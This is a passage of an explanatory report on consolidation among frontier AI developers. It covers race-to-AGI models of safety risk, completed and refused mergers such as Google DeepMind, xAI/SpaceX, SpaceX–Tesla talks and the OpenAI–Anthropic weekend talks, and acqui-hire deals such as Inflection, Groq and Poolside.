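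If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Armstrong and his colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, partly because joint projects could also reduce enmity.

The effect of a merger on risk depends on which teams merge. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the risk is 80%. If the leader absorbs the second team without becoming more capable, its lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the two followers instead pool their work and reach a capability of 0.85, the risk rises to 95%.

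When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can even lower the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Under these conditions, only weak teams neglect safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly shows that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but not all.

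Gan (2026) quantified the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He modelled a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its compute to safety, chooses a fixed share for making its models more capable and uses the rest to serve customers. Going slower gives safety research more time, but arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them.

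Gan took an 18-month takeoff period and a 75% risk of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the advantage of arriving early so that three laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. The three-laboratory row below is therefore an assumption, and the other rows are the model's results.

| Laboratories | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
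|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With more rivals, a laboratory has more competitors to win the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. A single laboratory would have no one to race and would bear the whole danger to the industry's value, so it would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Taken literally, the model implies that a merger from three laboratories to two would lower the risk by 22 percentage points, and a merger to one would lower it by 69.

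These gains depend heavily on the inputs. When Gan set the risk for three racing laboratories at 25%, a common rule cut it by 21 points, to 3.8%. He also assumed that adding laboratories does not change the industry's total danger if all do the same share of research. When he instead gave each laboratory a fixed amount of danger, some chose to do less research as the field grew, but total risk still rose in every case from one to five laboratories.

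A research share of 0.06% is implausible for a real company. In Gan's model, laboratories earn nothing from selling better models during takeoff and face no foreign competitors, so a single laboratory has little reason to hurry. Removing a laboratory from the model also removes its chips, whereas a merger would pool them. That difference matters because, in Kapelko's model, pooled resources bring deployment forward and leave less time for safety research, so cooperation can increase the expected damage.

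Developers might also slow down while remaining separate. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, the pace would be as slow as under the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, publication takes time, and developers keep some results private.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can observe each other's progress and adjust their speed at any time. Both race when the danger is low. When it is high, self-interest can lead them to hold back without a merger or a regulator, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can build a lead in secret before it releases a model. A merger would end that secrecy between the two firms, but any developer outside it could still advance in secret.

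## Mergers of whole laboratories, completed and refused

As of December 2026, no two independent frontier developers had merged. Google and Elon Musk have each combined an AI laboratory with other units they already controlled. The two known attempts to merge rivals involved OpenAI, and both failed.

| Year | Combination | Same controller beforehand? | Outcome | Effect on the number of independent frontier developers |
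|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | OpenAI and Tesla | No | OpenAI's other leaders refused | Would have left it unchanged |
| 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind | Yes | Completed | None |
| 2023 | OpenAI and Anthropic | No | Talks lapsed within days | Would have cut it by one |
| 2025 | OpenAI and a group led by xAI | No | OpenAI's board refused | Would have cut it by one |
| 2025 | xAI and X | Yes | Completed | None |
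| 2026 | xAI and SpaceX | Yes | Completed | None |
| 2026 | SpaceX and Tesla | Partly | Still in talks | Would leave it unchanged |

### Google Brain and DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The engineer Jeff Dean and others started Google Brain inside Google in 2011. DeepMind became known for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers at Brain helped invent the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models.

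DeepMind remained largely independent after its sale to Google, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. The Next Web described an internal rivalry between DeepMind and Google Brain. By 2022 Google was paying for two separate lines of large language models. DeepMind had built Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google Research, which housed Brain, had built PaLM.

DeepMind's managers had wanted more independence from Google. In *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, Singh (2021) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they proposed several structures, including a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use. According to the Journal, they argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Alphabet, Google's parent, ended the talks in April 2021. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google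 executives was to review DeepMind's work.

Two years later Alphabet did the opposite of what the managers had asked for and decided to merge DeepMind with Brain. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the combined unit, Google DeepMind, on 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alba and Love (2023) reported the change for Bloomberg as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI.

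Announcing the merger on Google's blog, Pichai argued that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would speed up progress. Hassabis told staff in a memo, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, that the work required more speed, closer collaboration and simpler ways of making decisions.

DeepMind's Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, even though DeepMind had lost the argument about autonomy. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai. His first big project was a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Google Research, which Dean had led, continued as a separate division under James Manyika.

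Since Alphabet owned both units, it did not have to agree on a price or an exchange of shares, and no outside owner could hold out for better terms. The merger did not change the number of developers, because Google already counted as one. Although common ownership allowed Alphabet to order the merger, it did so only nine years after buying DeepMind, when a competitor had overtaken it.

The multimodal models became the Gemini series, and they are the main evidence on whether the merger worked.

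| Model | First release | Standing at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | In Google's own tests, the largest version narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most benchmarks |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | Accepted much longer inputs than competing models |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | Competitive, but not a clear leader |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | First in a widely used ranking based on blind user votes |
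| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Ahead of OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks |
| Gemini 4 | By December 2026 | Among the strongest public models, with those of Anthropic and OpenAI |

TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) summarises an interview in which Mallaby, who wrote a book about Hassabis, gives the merger a good deal of credit. He says Hassabis brought "strike teams" to the combined unit, a way of working he knew from the video game industry. Hassabis moved researchers onto shared code and gave them defined goals, and within two and a half years Gemini outranked OpenAI's models on benchmarks. This explanation is plausible, because two groups with separate code cannot easily reuse each other's work, and chips that train two middling models could train one better model.

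However, Brain and DeepMind had begun to cooperate before the merger. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in March 2023 that the two units were working together on Gemini. Hassabis also told staff that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months". The merger may have made that cooperation last by giving one person the authority to settle disputes.

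ChatGPT probably caused both the merger and much of the recovery, because it gave Google a reason to reorganise and to spend. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips. Google would probably have built better models with that money whether or not it had merged the labs. In 2024 it also paid to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who then helped to lead Gemini.

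Comparison with other developers weakens the case further. So many developers had passed the original GPT-4 by late 2024 that the merger isn't needed to explain the performance of Google's early Gemini models. Gemini 3's lead over OpenAI is better evidence, because few developers overtook OpenAI. But Gemini 3 came 31 months after the merger, and much else had changed at Google by then.

Google then fell behind again under the same structure. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (August 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, which some people at the company blamed partly on low morale. The merger probably helped by ending duplicate work, but its effect can't be separated from the effects of money and urgency using public records. Records of how Google divided its chips between the two units before and after April 2023 would be much better evidence than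 model release dates.

The leaders of the merger have since changed roles or left. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management from Hassabis, who became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean left to start a company, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Axios also reported that several top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had gone to competing laboratories.

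The talent that a merger brings together can therefore leave later. Discovery Loop is independent, but Google is investing in it and will supply its cloud computing. Dean has described its purpose as scientific discovery, so it may never train frontier general-purpose models.

### X, xAI and SpaceX

Musk bought the social network Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded xAI the following year. In March 2025 xAI bought X with shares. Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt, and said the companies would combine their data, models, compute, distribution and staff. X gave xAI a continuing supply of new text to train on and an app where it could offer its Grok models. Because Musk controlled both companies, the price was not negotiated between independent parties.

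SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a value of $250 billion, more than double the $113 billion at which Musk had valued xAI and X together eleven months earlier. His main argument was that AI would soon need more electricity than could easily be supplied on Earth, and that SpaceX could launch solar-powered data centres into orbit. The deal also had a more immediate benefit for xAI, which was spending far more than it earned, because SpaceX had a profitable satellite internet business, Starlink, and easier access to investors.

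Neither deal reduced the number of frontier developers, because neither X nor SpaceX was one. The second may have prevented a reduction, because a developer with xAI's costs and no rich parent company might eventually have had to sell to a competitor. But the deals made xAI a stronger rival to the other developers.

### The talks between SpaceX and Tesla

Tesla invested about $2 billion in xAI in January 2026, according to Parekh's timeline, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. On 20 October, Tesla and SpaceX disclosed that committees of directors were considering a merger. Musk called it "a good idea". He pointed to the companies' joint chipmaking venture, Terafab, and to their shared interests in robotics, orbital data centres and connectivity (Sriram and Roy, 2026, *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom*).

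Some of those involved had hoped to agree terms before Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, but they did not. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders that the talks had progressed but that "we cannot guarantee" an agreement, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). Shareholders re-elected her, although ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors on voting, had recommended against it. Denholm leads Tesla's committee, so her defeat could have disrupted the talks.

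The main disagreement is about the exchange ratio, the number of SpaceX shares that Tesla's shareholders would receive for each of their shares. *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026) values SpaceX at roughly $1.8 trillion and Tesla at $1.6 trillion. Without a premium, Tesla's shareholders would own about 47% of the combined company. Investors and advisers expect them to want a premium of at least 20%, which would be about $480 for a share that traded at $400. At 20%, SpaceX would have to issue new shares worth $1.92 trillion, and Tesla's shareholders would own nearly 52%.

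Stuart Pearson, an analyst at Oxcap, thinks SpaceX would be overpaying and values Tesla at $180 a share. At that price, Tesla's shareholders would own only about 29% of the combined company. Investors seem to expect terms closer to what Tesla's side wants. Tesla's shares rose nearly 14% after Musk confirmed the talks, and SpaceX's fell about 6%, though other news may have moved both.

SpaceX's founder shares carry ten votes each, while every Tesla share carries one. If the merged company keeps SpaceX's system, Parekh estimates that Musk would have about 74% of the votes, compared with about 20% at Tesla today. Tesla's other shareholders could own about 40% of the company and be unable to outvote him.

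They do have some power before that point. The merger needs the votes of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, so an unvoted share counts against it. If Musk's own stake counts, the holders of about 38% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. SpaceX has said that any deal would also require Musk's approval, even though he takes no part in the talks. The committees are therefore negotiating terms that Musk can reject, and the directors know what he wants.

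Several governments would also review the merger. *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out in September that the merger would very likely exceed the European Commission's review thresholds and need the Commission's approval before closing. Dina considers China the harder case. Tesla has a large business there, while SpaceX works for the American military, which may worry Beijing. *Tesla-SpaceX merger could face regulatory hurdles over China operations* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reported in July that Tesla was considering selling its Chinese business before a merger. A sale could make approval easier, but the merged company would be smaller and Tesla would lose one of its most important markets.

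In the United States, the concern is less about direct competition than about supply. In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, a former Justice Department official told Gold (2026) that regulators usually see a merger between a supplier and a customer as good for competition because it can make supply chains more efficient, except when it lets the combined company shut out rivals. 新浪财经's *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Gold's report, gives the example that other makers of electric or self-driving cars might suffer if only Tesla's cars could use Starlink. Much would also depend on whether officials aligned with President Trump wanted a fight with a major Republican donor.

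Texas might be less friendly than Musk expected when he moved much of his business there. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, was elected state attorney general in November. According to 金融界's *德州候任总检察长称将严格审查特斯拉与SpaceX的潜在合并交易* (2026), he promised close scrutiny of any merger as large as one between Tesla and SpaceX, and said Musk had received favourable treatment because of his ties to the Republicans. *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (Ehsan, 2026) identifies a 1983 state law that could let Johnson slow the deal. Johnson would not discuss specific terms, so it is hard to tell whether he has a legal objection or only a political one.

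Parekh expects the votes and approvals to run into 2027 even if the committees agree by the end of the year. None of the concerns raised so far is about the number of frontier developers. Tesla builds AI for cars and robots but does not train leading general-purpose models, so the merger would not change that number. The merger could still matter for later consolidation, because a company worth about $3.5 trillion could afford to buy almost any other developer with its own shares.

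### The plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla

Musk made a similar argument about scale almost nine years ago, when he was a co-chair of OpenAI and its largest donor. In 2017 the founders agreed that a charity could not raise enough money to compete with Google. They discussed creating a for-profit company, but Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, according to the account OpenAI published in 2024 with some of their emails.

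The talks broke down over these demands. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman told Musk in an email that the proposed structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI. Musk later exhibited the email in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Brockman raised the same worry in his journal, which came out at the trial of Musk v. Altman in 2026, asking whether he and his colleagues wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* also quotes Brockman in Musk's favor, saying that Musk was famous, had resources and had a good sense of what to work on.

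Early in 2018 Musk forwarded an email from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's self-driving research. Karpathy suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, which could use the profits from self-driving cars to pay for AI research. Musk agreed and wrote that Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google, though he thought the chance was small.

OpenAI's other leaders refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018. They did not dispute that they needed far more money, and a year later they created a commercial company and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which did not demand control in return for funding as Musk had. This account relies heavily on documents that OpenAI chose to publish, but Brockman's journal, which he presumably did not write for use in court, supports it.

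Tesla was not a frontier developer in 2018 and is not one now, so its merger with OpenAI would not have reduced the number of frontier developers. But OpenAI would have lost its independence, and Musk might not have founded xAI. The refusal probably left the world with one more frontier developer.

### OpenAI's weekend talks with Anthropic

The proposal that came closest to joining two leading rivals was a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November 2023. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from Musk v. Altman, the board discussed the merger that Saturday or Sunday. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over the combined company.

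Sutskever, one of the directors, testified that he did not know whether Helen Toner, another director, had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Press reports that week said OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and that he had declined both to replace Altman and to merge. But Sutskever recalled that on a call with the board, Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one colleague were excited about the idea, though they also raised practical difficulties.

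Sutskever "really did not want" the merger and gave no other reason when the lawyer asked why. The other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and none of them opposed it. He recalled that the proposal went no further because of Anthropic's difficulties, though he did not know what they were. The talks lasted "extremely briefly".

Anthropic's investors may have been one difficulty. Amazon and Google had both promised it large sums that autumn, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so the merged developer would have had three competing technology companies as backers. OpenAI's staff were another difficulty, because most of what Anthropic would have gained was their knowledge, and within days more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned. He was back five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies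 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Old quarrels must have made a merger harder to agree on. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. Sutskever wrote in a memo before Altman's dismissal that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He conceded in the deposition that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but he thought they were unfair. A merger led by Amodei would have reopened that dispute, this time with Amodei in charge.

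OpenAI's governance, by contrast, was hardly an obstacle. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and investors did not elect it, so over a weekend four directors could seriously consider giving the company's leadership to a competitor. But the board still depended on employees who were free to leave. After employees forced Altman's return, the proposal also lost its supporters on the board. Toner left, and Tasha McCauley resigned that month, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

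The proposed merger with Anthropic does not appear to be a precedent for the assist clause, even though OpenAI considered joining a safety-minded competitor. Neither Sutskever nor the lawyer questioning him mentioned the Charter in their exchange about the merger. The board was looking for new leadership in a crisis, and nobody is on record as arguing that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

### Musk's bid for OpenAI

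In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk's xAI offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk, who had sued OpenAI six months earlier, said he wanted to return it to open, safety-focused work. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, testified in 2026 that the offer surprised him.

The board unanimously refused within days, and Taylor announced that OpenAI was not for sale. At an ordinary public company, Musk could have bypassed the directors by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders or by asking them to elect a new board. The nonprofit had no shareholders, so only its directors could accept the offer.

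The price of Musk's bid also mattered because OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which the nonprofit would give up control in return for a stake in the company. A public offer of $97.4 billion made it harder to justify a smaller stake. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI remained a charity and stopped trying to sell its assets. This suggests he wanted to obstruct the restructuring at least as much as he wanted to buy OpenAI, although he might well have completed the purchase if the board had accepted.

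The refusal looks good in hindsight, even financially. After the restructuring, the nonprofit kept control of the company's board and held a stake worth about $130 billion. By September 2026 that stake was worth about twice what Musk's group had offered for everything the nonprofit owned.

A higher bid from Musk would probably have failed too. He was suing OpenAI and ran a direct competitor, and the directors had to weigh the money against their charitable mission. A federal jury has since found for OpenAI and Altman after a three-week trial, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict makes Musk less likely to gain control of OpenAI through the courts.

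### How far the cases generalise

In these cases, frontier developers merged only when they already had the same owner. But only two of the cases were attempts to combine independent frontier developers, which is too few to establish a rule. Even if such attempts succeeded half the time, two in a row would both fail a quarter of the time.

OpenAI was a party to both failed attempts and to the earlier refused merger with Tesla. Its nonprofit board, its long dispute with Musk and its shared past with Anthropic's founders are unusual. A merger between two Chinese start-ups with the same investors and no such history might meet much less resistance. No competition authority had to decide on either attempt, so their failure doesn't show that the law would have stopped them.

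Companies have probably refused more than three mergers, since they have good reason to keep failed talks secret when the news can unsettle staff and investors. Musk's lawsuit led Sutskever to testify under oath about one negotiation that lasted a few days. Without that testimony, the public would have little more than anonymous press reports about it. Some of the refused mergers may have failed over price alone.

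The cases are more useful as evidence of what is possible. In November 2023 a few directors and executives came close to serious negotiations to merge two of the leading AI developers, without public debate or visible preparation. OpenAI was then in a crisis that had little to do with its technology or finances, and forecasts based only on market shares and training costs would have missed it.

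## Hiring a rival's team and licensing its technology

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Microsoft already held a licence to OpenAI's models, so it could have taken over most of what made OpenAI a frontier developer without buying the company or needing its nonprofit board's approval. Altman's return to OpenAI made the plan unnecessary. Four months later Microsoft made a similar arrangement with a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made deals of their own.

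### How an acqui-hire works

The buyer pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and license it to others. The fee is often far more than the licence alone would be worth, because it also has to satisfy the start-up's investors, whose company would lose most of its value if the researchers simply resigned. The start-up passes most of the fee on to these investors. Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million in the Inflection deal, and Inflection's investors reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times what they had put in.

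The buyer then offers jobs to the founders and key researchers. It can leave out anyone it doesn't want, which would be harder if it bought the whole company. The start-up may also promise not to sue over the hiring. About $30 million of Microsoft's payment to Inflection was reportedly for such a promise.

The remaining company keeps its software and customers but usually stops developing frontier models, because its leading researchers have left and the licensing fee has gone to investors instead of paying for chips.

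Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a developer of coding models, is the largest known acqui-hire of 2026, but it departs from this pattern in that the three founders are staying at Poolside. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) gives the terms from a letter Poolside sent its investors. Nvidia is paying $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence and offering jobs to 109 employees. Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in the remaining company at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment, which implies a stake of about 7.7%.

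Nvidia's deal with Poolside is in substance an acqui-hire, because Nvidia gets the engineers and the system they used to build their models, and Poolside's investors get their payout. Gear Live identifies that system as the one behind Poolside's Laguna series. Poolside told its investors that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", and the founders' decision to stay gives that description some support.

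### Why buyers prefer it to a purchase

An acqui-hire is faster than an acquisition. A company planning a large acquisition in the United States has to notify the competition authorities and usually wait at least 30 days, and an in-depth investigation can take a year. An exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not, and neither do job offers. This probably explains why the licences are non-exclusive. The buyer gives up little by accepting a non-exclusive licence, since it employs the people who know how to use the technology.

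Authorities can still investigate afterwards, but by then they have fewer options. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) describes a Justice Department investigation into whether Nvidia structured its deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department opened it shortly after Nvidia announced the deal in December 2025. It could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. An authority can make a buyer sell a subsidiary but cannot order engineers to return to their old employer. Meta's outright purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, proved easier to reverse. The Information reported in August 2026 that Manus would become independent again as the deal unwound.

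The buyer also takes on less liability. The buyer of a whole company normally takes on its debts, leases and lawsuits, including any copyright claims over training data. Under a licence these stay with the start-up, although this doesn't protect the buyer completely. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders, and in 2025 a federal judge let her case against both go ahead.

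Nvidia's accounts give a rare indication of what a buyer is paying for. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia paid $13 billion for the Groq deal at closing, with another $4 billion due within a year. It recorded $2.5 billion of this as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of the price above the value of the separately identifiable assets. Under accounting rules, goodwill includes the value of a trained workforce. The technology that Nvidia officially licensed therefore accounts for only about 15% of the price.

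Under American rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, not a single asset. In its accounts for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia also listed the unpaid part of the price as "accrued purchase consideration". The accounts suggest that Nvidia and its accountants saw the deal as more than a licence, but they don't settle whether it was a merger under competition law, which has its own tests.

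### The main deals

The table covers the best-known deals since 2024. Most of the sums and staff numbers come from press reports, and the companies have confirmed only some of them.

| Deal | Sum | Staff who moved | What became of the remaining company | Did a frontier developer disappear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of three founders and most of about 70 employees | Turned to AI software for businesses | Probably yes |
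| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, other founders and most employees | Kept a small team working on AI agents | No, it was already giving up |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 employees | Runs its chatbot app, relying more on other developers' open models | No, but a capable developer stopped training large models |
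| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake | The chief executive and a small group | Still sells training data; cut 14% of its staff a month later | No, it was a supplier |
| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 of 250 employees | Cognition, another coding start-up, bought it within days | No, it made a coding tool |
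| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion in Nvidia's accounts; $20 billion in press reports | The founder and most employees | Runs a cloud service under new management | No, it designed chips |
| Nvidia–Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for a stake | Offers to 109 employees | The founders continue its research | No, but a would-be one lost most of its chance |

Meta's deal with Scale AI differs from the others because Meta bought shares. The shares are non-voting, and buying non-voting shares, like taking a non-exclusive licence, generally does not require advance notice to the American authorities.

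Inflection is the strongest case of a frontier developer disappearing. It had raised $1.3 billion nine months before the deal and was building a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In the month of the deal, it released a model that came close to GPT-4 in Inflection's own tests. Its chatbot, Pi, earned very little, so the company would have needed much more money before long, but it was still competing at the frontier when Microsoft hired its team. Later that year, Inflection's new chief executive said the company would no longer try to build next-generation models.

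Adept and Character.AI had weaker positions. When Adept announced its deal, it said that continuing to build its own general models would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money. Character.AI trained its own large language models, but for an entertainment app, and they did not rank among the best general-purpose models. Its interim chief executive later called the cost of training frontier models prohibitive. Google gained more from the deal than Character.AI's position would suggest, because it brought the company's co-founder, Noam Shazeer, back to Google to work on Gemini.

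The deals for Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq made up about three-quarters of the roughly $44 billion in the table. None of the three was a frontier developer, but the deals affect competition in other ways. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale AI after Meta bought its stake, presumably because they did not want a rival's partner to see what data they were ordering. Groq had offered an alternative to Nvidia's chips for running AI models. Most of its employees moved to Nvidia, according to 杨's *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, a Chinese-language account of Bloomberg's reporting. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported Google's proposed deal for another supplier, Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI agents.

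Poolside is harder to judge. It wanted to reach the frontier and trained its own models, but late in 2025 it tried to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, missed a six-week deadline and lost the cluster, and concluded that it would soon be unable to compete. The $12 billion valuation suggests that the remaining company still has good prospects, but Nvidia agreed to that figure as part of the same package. The comparison with Groq is less encouraging, since investors valued Groq at about $7 billion before its deal and, as Dina reports, at $3.5 billion in August 2026.

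An acqui-hire can also turn the buyer into a developer. Inflection's former staff formed the core of Microsoft AI, which released its own large language model in 2025. Poolside's engineers are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models, and Nvidia is developing a version that could have more than a trillion parameters. If that model reaches the frontier, the deal will have helped add an independent developer. So far, acqui-hires seem to have changed the number of independent developers very little. They have moved researchers from start-ups that had to raise money for chips to companies that already had plenty.

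None of these deals involved one of today's leading developers, probably in part because of the price. To satisfy the investors, the buyer would have to pay a fee close to the company's value, which can be hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would also have to compensate employees for any shares they gave up by leaving. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 avoided the fee to investors, because the employees were ready to leave even if the investors got nothing. A leading developer is therefore most vulnerable to an acqui-hire when its staff have turned against its board.

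### Ordinary purchases

AI developers also buy many small companies outright, and these purchases should not count as consolidation among frontier developers. In November 2026 Meta bought Conductor, whose app lets software engineers run several AI coding agents at once. The team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, so Meta may have wanted the staff as much as the product. The app ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others (Dina, 2026, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel*), so it depended on frontier models that other companies had trained.

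On the day news of the deal broke, OpenAI announced that it would buy Pierre Computer Company, which makes tools for storing and managing code. OpenAI's deployment arm had already agreed to buy Northslope, a firm that helps businesses use AI, according to Dina's *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (2026). The French developer Mistral had made three acquisitions by September, the last an advertising start-up, according to Dina's *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026* (2026). Even Nvidia's $12.93 billion agreement to buy Hugging Face is for a platform where other developers publish their models.

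Such purchases can still make it harder for competitors to reach customers. Conductor let engineers use rival companies' agents in the same app. Its hosted service closed on 20 November, and the desktop app will get new models only until early 2027.

### Lost rivals or orderly exits

Critics of acqui-hires argue that they remove future rivals before they appear in market statistics. If a company with 25% of the market absorbs a start-up with 0.5%, the HHI rises by only 25 points, even if the start-up's team could have built a leading model two years later. In a letter to the competition authorities, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal called deals like Nvidia's with Groq de facto mergers. The prices partly support the critics. Nvidia's licence fee to Poolside comes to $55 million per job offer, compared with about $9 million per employee at Inflection. Part of the fee pays for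 software, but it is still a lot to pay for the team of a company with no future.

Defenders reply that these companies could no longer pay for the compute they needed. Without a deal they would have shrunk or closed, and many of their researchers would have joined the same large companies anyway. A licence fee at least returns money to investors, who can put it into the next start-up. Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* describes investors rushing to fund new research laboratories, with Nvidia backing most of them. The prospect of a payout may encourage such investments, but it may also encourage founders to build a team to sell rather than a lasting competitor.

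The defenders are probably right about Adept and mostly right about Character.AI. Inflection fits the critics' account better, because it had money and chips when its team left. Poolside fits both accounts. It ran out of options, but the $7 billion it got from Nvidia in August was more than three times what it had failed to raise a few months earlier. Nvidia could have kept it in the race with less money and a supply of chips. But Nvidia had reportedly been willing to invest up to $1 billion in the failed round, so other investors' doubts also contributed to the outcome.

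Nvidia faced a similar choice over Reflection AI in October 2026. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024, and Nvidia had supplied $800 million of a $2 billion funding round. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) lists an acqui-hire, a larger stake and more chips among the options under discussion. Reflection had released its first model a week earlier and had contracts for compute with SpaceX and the cloud provider Nebius, so a lack of chips doesn't seem to have been forcing it out. More chips or money could keep it independent, while an acqui-hire would probably end its attempt to reach the frontier. The talks were at an early stage, and it is unclear whether they led to an agreement.

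## Cloud and chip companies' stakes in AI developers

A larger Nvidia stake in Reflection would let Reflection stay independent while relying more heavily on Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted a similar trade-off on a far larger scale. Most of their biggest outside investors sell them cloud services or chips, and several also train competing models. These stakes don't formally reduce the number of developers, so their importance depends on how much influence they give the investors.

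### Who owns what

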